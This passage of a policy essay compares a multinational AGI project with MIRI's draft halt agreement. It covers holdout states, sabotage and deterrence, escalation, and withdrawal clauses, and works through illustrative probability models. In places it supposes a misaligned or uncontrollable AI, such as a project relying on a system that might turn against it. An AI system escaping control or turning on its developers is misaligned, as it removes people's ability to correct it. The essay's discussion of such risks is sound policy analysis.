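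China might choose not to interfere. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller suggests that it might prefer to follow closely behind the United States and copy what works. But to lengthen its lead, a project would need to keep its methods secret, which would remove this reason for leaving it alone. Mueller also suggests that a multinational group without China might reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington. The allies would need to have real power over the project and show that they had it.

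If both sides' threats work, neither the project nor the holdout can finish building AGI. That would prevent a dangerous race, but the project's members would not get the AGI they had paid for.

### Detection, attribution and escalation

MAIM requires each state to notice when a rival is getting close to something dangerous. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what is being trained there, and the decisive advance may be an algorithm. Mueller expects outsiders to struggle to monitor progress towards AGI, and points out that leaders will act on what they believe, whether or not it is true.

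False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. Intelligence services detect 90% of real bids, but also raise an alarm in 10% of the years when there is none. The chance that an alarm is real is then

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.

A state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two times in three, even with these fairly good intelligence services.

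Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which helps a saboteur hide. This makes sabotage easier to carry out but also harder to deter because, as Mueller explains, threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. The project might also blame a rival for a run that failed on its own. But an attack small enough to conceal may not do much damage.

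The most serious criticism of MAIM is that it could lead to escalation. Retaliating in kind may not deter a state that is losing, because it might gladly sacrifice its own AI project to destroy the leader's. The leader would then have to threaten something worse, and each side might go further than it intended. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks, because MAIM works only if states are willing to attack, perhaps repeatedly, while nuclear deterrence works when nobody attacks.

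### MIRI's ladder of protective actions

MIRI's draft agreement for a halt sets out steps in advance to control escalation. When one member suspects another of breaking the rules, the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the matter, the Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China, can demand more monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

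The next step is "protective actions," which members may also use against outsiders. These include cyber operations, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The draft also limits these actions. There must be credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, and the action must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or change the target's government. The Executive Council reviews every action, but a member can act before the review.

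The most important safeguard is the members' promise not to treat a legitimate protective action as aggression and not to retaliate against it, but a holdout has made no such promise. It might see a carefully limited strike as the start of a war, whatever the attacker said publicly. The legal case is also uncertain. MIRI invokes the right of self-defence, but Mueller notes that preventive war is usually illegal, though striking just before an enemy attacks may be legal.

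A joint AGI project would have even more trouble justifying this escalation ladder. Members of MIRI's proposed agreement would demand that outsiders stop work the members had already stopped, whereas the project's members would be threatening to bomb a country for trying to build much the same thing they were building.

### Would a nuclear-armed state believe the threat?

The precedents are not encouraging. Iran and Iraq, MIRI's main examples of military action, had no nuclear weapons. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

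Whether an attack on a nuclear power could be rational depends on how dangerous its AI is. Let p be the chance that the holdout causes a catastrophe if members leave it alone, s the chance that an attack would prevent that catastrophe, and v the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war. If nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, attacking lowers the total risk only if

v < sp / (1 − (1 − s)p).

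In the earlier invented examples, the holdout's system had a 70% chance of being unsafe when alignment was moderately hard and a 20% chance when it was easy. Suppose an unsafe system always causes a catastrophe.

| Chance that the attack works | Alignment moderate, p = 0.7 | Alignment easy, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | War risk must be below 54% | War risk must be below 11% |
| 10% | War risk must be below 19% | War risk must be below 2% |

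The lower row seems more accurate for China, which could rebuild with its own chips and would be on guard after the first attack. The threat would deter China only if its leaders believed that members were frightened enough to accept these risks. A project that was itself building AGI would struggle to convince them.

In another essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will change the basic logic of nuclear deterrence. He thinks it is unlikely to make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defence against nuclear weapons. Even a state with an enormous economic advantage would have little ability to coerce North Korea, let alone China. If he is right, members couldn't force a nuclear power to stop. But a nuclear power that lost the race would be in less danger than MAIM assumes, so it would have less reason to sabotage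 the winner.

Small-scale sabotage is a more believable threat than an air strike, because a nuclear power would probably not start a war over a failed training run. But nobody knows in advance how much interference it would tolerate, and a series of small delays would not stop it.

### Which holdouts can members coerce, and will they join afterwards?

Coercion works best against states that depend on others for chips. Members could probably contain North Korea without threatening force, because its nuclear weapons may protect a data centre from attack but don't help it get chips. A medium-sized country with an existing supercomputer could resist for longer, but sanctions and the loss of replacement chips would put it under growing pressure. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are harder to threaten, because members need their products. China can resist every tool in the table to some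 extent, and the United States could resist them more easily if it were the holdout.

Pressure can also make a state less willing to join later. One of the main attractions of Forethought's project is the right to buy frontier chips, which will be worth less to China as its own chip industry improves. Chip controls encourage that improvement, so they may gradually weaken both the threat of withholding chips and the offer to sell them.

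Controls can still help in a negotiation, as the suspension of the rare-earth dispute showed, but the holdout must believe that joining would end the pressure. Members could publish the conditions for lifting their restrictions, much as MIRI requires for protective actions. Washington's frequent policy changes make such a promise harder to believe, so China might reasonably want several supplier countries to guarantee it.

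Sabotage or an attack would be much harder to undo. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to war out of desperation, and thinks a Chinese government facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. Even if China did not respond with force, its leaders would have good reason to think the project had been hostile from the start. They would be unlikely to close their own AI programme and join the countries that had just attacked them.

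## Does a halt suffer from the same weakness?

A halt has the same weakness as a joint project, because one capable state that carries on alone can defeat either. A halt is worse in one respect, since its members stop advancing while the outsider catches up. But it gives the outsider less to copy, steal and fear, which may make the outsider easier to restrain. Which plan works better against an outsider depends mostly on how hard alignment is.

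### What MIRI's draft would stop

In November 2025, MIRI, a research institute, published its draft agreement for a halt. The United States and China would lead, and other countries would join later. Members would stop AI development before anyone built a system that could automate AI research, and the halt would last as long as necessary, perhaps decades. People could keep using existing AI.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, the limit that MAGIC's designers suggested in 2023. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft says that American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve them on site. The ban on further training of an existing model starts lower, at 10^23.

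Members would also move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that inspectors can enter. Smaller groups are little use for breaking the main limit, because at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, even 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, though they could perform 10^22 in about 18 days.

Limits on compute alone would fail within a few years, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. A run of 10^22 operations, just small enough to escape monitoring, could match today's run of 10^24 after 4.2 years at the threefold annual progress MIRI assumes, or after 2.6 years at the sixfold rate, according to the earlier catch-up formula. If the research continued long enough, ordinary home computers would become dangerous, and MIRI doubts anyone could or should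 monitor those.

The Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the halt by unanimous consent. China would therefore have as much power over the halt as the United States, and far more than Forethought's plan would give it over a joint project.

MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. It suggests building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with steps such as secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps. Verified limits on training come much later.

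### One reckless outsider

In its essay on states that stay outside the agreement, MIRI concedes the main objection, that a single incautious project elsewhere could "nullify the caution and sacrifice of all party states". Partial membership also slows down only the careful countries, while the reckless ones race ahead.

An outsider could undermine a halt long before it finished building AGI. Members that doubted they could stop the outsider might abandon the agreement and join the race. AI companies in outside countries would avoid the costs of complying, so their competitors elsewhere would lobby their own governments not to join.

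MIRI still thinks a partial halt can work, mainly because an outsider with few chips can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Besides using the coercive tools already described, members could offer newcomers access to their computing clusters for approved purposes, and rich members could help poor ones pay for monitoring. Members could also ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, so that careless companies couldn't undercut careful ones. If an outsider found a more efficient way to train dangerous AI, the agreement's technical body could tighten the limits immediately and keep them in force for up to 30 days without the Council's approval.

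This is a good answer to a small holdout, but only if the countries that own very large numbers of advanced chips join, a condition MIRI calls vital. According to the draft, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The halt MIRI defends would therefore cover nearly all advanced chips, even though some countries would not join.

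If China or the United States refused to join, MIRI would try to bring it in with economic incentives, then sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. Neither country is easy to pressure, so the essay doesn't solve the problem of a major power staying outside. MIRI plans to prevent that problem from arising.

### The same holdout, facing a project or a halt

The fairest comparison puts the same capable state outside each plan.

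| | Joint project | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Members' lead | Can last while the project keeps developing | Shrinks from the first day |
| AI for defence | New models, if members can trust them | Only models that already exist |
| What a holdout can steal | Each new model and method | Old models and methods |
| What a holdout fears | Defeat by the project's AI | Sanctions, sabotage or a sudden restart |
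| Knowledge a holdout can copy | Keeps growing unless the project keeps it secret | Grows more slowly |
| What inspectors must check | The ban, and the project's own conduct | The ban |

The lost lead is a serious disadvantage. Members that halted with a seven-month lead would lose it within 14 months, even if the holdout slowed to half speed, and would then fall behind. They could make up some of the difference by restarting, because MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place instead of destroying them. But a member could also use those chips to break the agreement before anyone can intervene. MIRI accepts this risk because it wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

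A halt also leaves its members to defend themselves with old AI, perhaps against an outsider whose models are better. This matters more if alignment is easy, because a project could then use its own advanced AI to find and repair security flaws before a holdout exploited them. If alignment is hard, the project would be relying on a system that might turn against it. MIRI doubts that defence would keep up with attack in either case. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to stop, and attackers could do great harm before defenders had protected everything.

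The risk of theft favours a halt over a joint project, because a halt creates nothing new to steal. This advantage is smaller the later the halt begins. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that AI developers fall far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state. They add that stolen models would let more people do frontier research, which would make a later pause harder to coordinate. If members stopped only after somebody had built a model that could automate AI research, one stolen copy might let the holdout continue without them. Governments would then have to control who ran AI models as well as who trained them.

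An outsider has less to fear from a halt in one respect, because the members are not building anything that could defeat it. With no rival to beat, a lone holdout might also take more care than one in a race, as in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. But it would be more tempted to continue, since it could win without competition. It would also still have reasons to hurry, because members might attack its data centres or restart their own programmes. A halt backed by the threat of force would therefore reassure mainly states that are willing to stop. MIRI expects that a state might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could get there before others stopped it.

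Stopping the members' research should slow the holdout too, at least if it depends on copying them. By the catch-up formula, a holdout with a hundredth of the compute it needs would take about 11 years instead of 2.6 if it relied on its own research and improved its algorithms only 1.5-fold a year. A project could have a similar effect by keeping its methods secret, but it would have to protect a growing stock of discoveries, while under a halt the members would only have to protect existing ones.

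This helps least against China, which does a lot of AI research itself. One discovery could also make up for years of slow progress. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the threefold rate. Barnett and Scher list reasons why research might get harder for an isolated state, such as good ideas becoming harder to find. But they leave open whether a chip shortage would push its researchers to find better algorithms sooner.

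A halt has a simpler rule to verify, because any training run above the limit breaks it, whoever conducts the run. A project's members must check both that nobody is training outside the project and that the project itself is following its rules. The halt's rule is still hard to check, because the same chips can run an old model, which the agreement allows, or train a new one, which it forbids. MIRI thinks inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. It would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to check the research ban.

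None of these inspections would take place in the holdout, which has not agreed to them. Easier verification would help members trust one another, which might keep them from leaving, but it would do little to show them what the holdout was building.

### Adding the chance that the holdout stops

The earlier formula for a safe outcome assumed that the first AGI settled everything and that the holdout carried on. Now let d be the chance that something holds the outsider back, whether a bargain, a shortage of chips or outside pressure. As before, w is the project's chance of finishing first, p is the chance that its hurried system is safe, and h is the chance that the holdout's is. Let m be the chance of a safe outcome if the project has a monopoly. Then

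project = d × m + (1 − d) × (w × p + (1 − w) × h).

For the halt, let v be the chance that the world eventually reaches a safe outcome if the halt holds. If the holdout carries on, it builds the first AGI alone:

halt = d × v + (1 − d) × h.

The numbers are again invented. Start with the earlier example, in which m is 0.8 and a hurried project with a rival has a 0.44 chance of a safe outcome. Let d be 0.5 for both plans, and let v be 0.8:

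project = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.62

halt = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

A halt and a multinational project work equally well if the holdout stops developing AGI. If it continues, the project at least has a chance of building a safer system first, so the project is the better plan overall.

Now make alignment harder than in any of the earlier examples. A monopoly succeeds with probability 0.4, a hurried project's system is safe with probability 0.15, and the holdout's with probability 0.05. With w still at 0.7, the chance of a safe outcome in a race is

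0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.12.

The comparison then becomes

project = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.26

halt = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425.

The next table adds the easy and hard cases from the earlier comparison, and calls the new example "very hard".

| Alignment | Project, holdout stops | Project, holdout continues | Project overall | Halt, holdout stops | Halt, holdout continues | Halt overall |
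|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Hard | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.435 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Very hard | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 |

The reversal comes mainly from what happens when the holdout stops. A monopoly's chance of success falls from 0.8 in the moderate case to 0.4 in the very hard case, because a project with plenty of time may still build an unsafe system. A halt's chance stays at 0.8 because nobody has to build anything until they know how to do it safely. The project's advantage when the holdout continues also shrinks, from 0.14 to 0.07.

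Keeping v at 0.8 favors the halt, because the halt must last longer if alignment is very hard, and a longer halt has more chances to fail. Even so, in the very hard case, the halt does better than the project as long as v stays above 0.47.

A more basic objection is that a project with a monopoly could also stop. If its members were willing to wait as long as the halt's members, its monopoly would also be worth 0.8, and it would never do worse than a halt in this comparison. The numbers are based on the assumption that an organisation founded to build AGI would probably build it, much as Soares predicted. The case for a halt therefore rests partly on distrust of the people who would run the project.

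The value of d may also differ between the plans. If a halt frightens the holdout less, it may have a better chance of getting the holdout to stop. To match a project with a 50% chance, a halt would need a 64% chance in the moderate case and a 28% chance in the very hard case.

A lone holdout might also take more care. In the moderate case, the halt and the project would score equally if the absence of a rival raised the safety of the holdout's system from 0.3 to 0.44. But some members would regard even a safe AGI controlled by the holdout as no better than a disaster. By their standards, the halt scores 0.40 in the moderate case and the project scores 0.575. Their objection changes little in the very hard case, because the holdout's system would almost certainly be unsafe anyway.

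### Leaving the halt when an outsider catches up

Finke considers what members should do if an outsider starts to catch up. In his example, the NATO countries and China have joined a halt, while a few less capable states remain outside it.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving some treaties, if nobody foresaw the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis for the country's consent, and if the change radically alters its remaining obligations. Finke thinks the most likely such change is a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories have. But a country that had signed MIRI's draft might struggle to claim that such a rival was unforeseen, because the draft discusses non-signatories at length.

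Finke therefore recommends an explicit right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He imagines an outsider that was well behind, but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre. Construction can take as little as four months, so a member that gave notice when it began would be free to train by the time the data centre was ready. If both then trained for three months, they would finish together, seven months after construction began. The member would fall a month behind for each month it took to notice the construction.

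Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had longer ones. MIRI's draft sets the period at 12 months, during which the departing country must help to neutralise its capacity to build superintelligence. Finke's clause protects a member from an outsider, whereas MIRI's protects everyone else from a member that leaves. A country following MIRI's procedure would still be giving up its capacity when the outsider finished training in the seventh month, and would have to rely on the coalition to stop the outsider by other means.

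An easy exit makes a halt less stable, though. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences, but each side could withdraw in response to extraordinary events. The United States left in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states, none of which were parties to it. American worry about what these weaker outsiders might do later was enough to bring down the agreement.

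Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The clause would then tempt members to withdraw more than it would protect them.

Overall, he recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for safe development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A fixed end date makes a halt easier to accept, but developers that expected it to lapse would spend the last years preparing to race.

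Forming a joint project could be one condition for ending a halt. Finke thinks this condition would be easy to verify, but if it required a particular state to join, that state could keep everyone else stopped by refusing. This reverses the holdout problem and is much less dangerous, because the reluctant state would also be bound by the halt and could not race ahead while the others waited.

### Why not develop slowly instead?

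Barnett and Scher prefer a halt partly because they think nobody wins a race to superintelligence. If the first system is misaligned, it makes little difference which country built it. They compare four broad futures and rate the risk of four kinds of catastrophe in each.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
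| Light regulation, as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher's ratings are their own judgements and do not cover a multinational project. A coalition without China would probably carry many of the national project's risks, though the allies in it might reduce the danger of a lasting American dictatorship. Barnett and Scher also rate a halt, but they assume that countries have managed to put it in place. They list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks but give no probability that it would fail, so they compare the prizes without estimating d in the formula.

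They acknowledge that their case requires governments to reach a lasting consensus, inspectors to be able to enforce it, and alignment to be hard. They also call a halt an incomplete strategy, because the world would still have to decide what to do next. For now, they mainly ask for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could build this without agreeing in advance to use it.

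Some who share the fears of halt advocates prefer controlled development, in which governments gain control of the race and then let AI advance slowly. The best-known example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The two camps agree on most of the early steps, such as tracking chips and verifying limits on training, but disagree about what governments should do once they have control.

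Part of the dispute is whether AI systems able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust, a question raised in the first section. Supporters of a shutdown think they would be. They also argue that a long halt need not end in a sudden leap, because governments that can stop AI development can also resume it gradually.

The length of a halt matters most for holdouts. Over 30 years, a government might withdraw, a new power might emerge or chips might spread to countries that now have none. Some supporters of controlled development have run war games of such agreements and report that the agreements often broke down. They gave no figures, and a game lasting a few hours may exaggerate how readily governments would leave. The result also counts against controlled development, which needs rivals to keep an agreement, but it is a reason to prefer whichever plan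 needs the agreement for less time.

If a halt has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.95^10) and a 21% chance of surviving 30. Reducing the yearly risk to 2% would raise these chances to 82% and 55%. Barnett and Scher say a halt would have to be sturdier than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later after a change of president.

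Making the agreement harder to leave would reduce this risk, and the people who reported the war games favour doing so. But it would also make governments that worry about outsiders less willing to sign. Finke's short notice period and MIRI's long one are attempts to balance these problems, and neither has been tested in practice.

### Could one country stop first?

A halt could begin with one country. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first if its lead were large enough, and use the time to negotiate with China. Pausing would be a sacrifice, so it would give China good evidence that the United States took the danger seriously. If the American lead were small, the two countries would have to stop together.

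Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, similarly recommends on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to reach a deal. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland recommends that the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

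This makes the first stage of a halt a limited risk. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and negotiates for four months without success. Its lead would shrink to three months if China had continued at full speed, or to five if China had slowed by half. The United States would have less time for safety work in the race that followed, but it would still be ahead. The difficult part would be admitting, before the lead was gone, that the talks had failed.

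Few developers want to take that risk alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI progress.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland replies that making them that small would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

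In the same essay, Amodei announced a small act of unilateral restraint. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that these companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that largest usual lead.

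Anthropic's six-week pause seems to have postponed dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland reports a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model, or about 5% to 7% of the length of the pause, though his group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect was small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run and carried on with research and development.

A shorter pause can do more if it slows the research itself. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Using the same group's latest model of AI progress, Gould and Bostock (2026) find in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model. They are still modest because researchers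 can use the previous model in the meantime, which is only slightly worse.

The six-week delay is an imperfect guide to a halt by states. MIRI's halt would stop research as well as the training run and would bind every developer in the member countries, whereas Anthropic's American competitors were free to continue. A government that stopped all of its companies for six weeks would delay its own programme by much more than three days, and would give up more of its lead if a rival state carried on.

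Anthropic also asked for nothing in return, whereas a state could offer to extend its pause if others joined. Outsiders could not easily tell how much the company had given up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A rival government would suspect the same of an American halt and would have much more at stake, so it would want inspectors in the data centres before it believed that anything had stopped.
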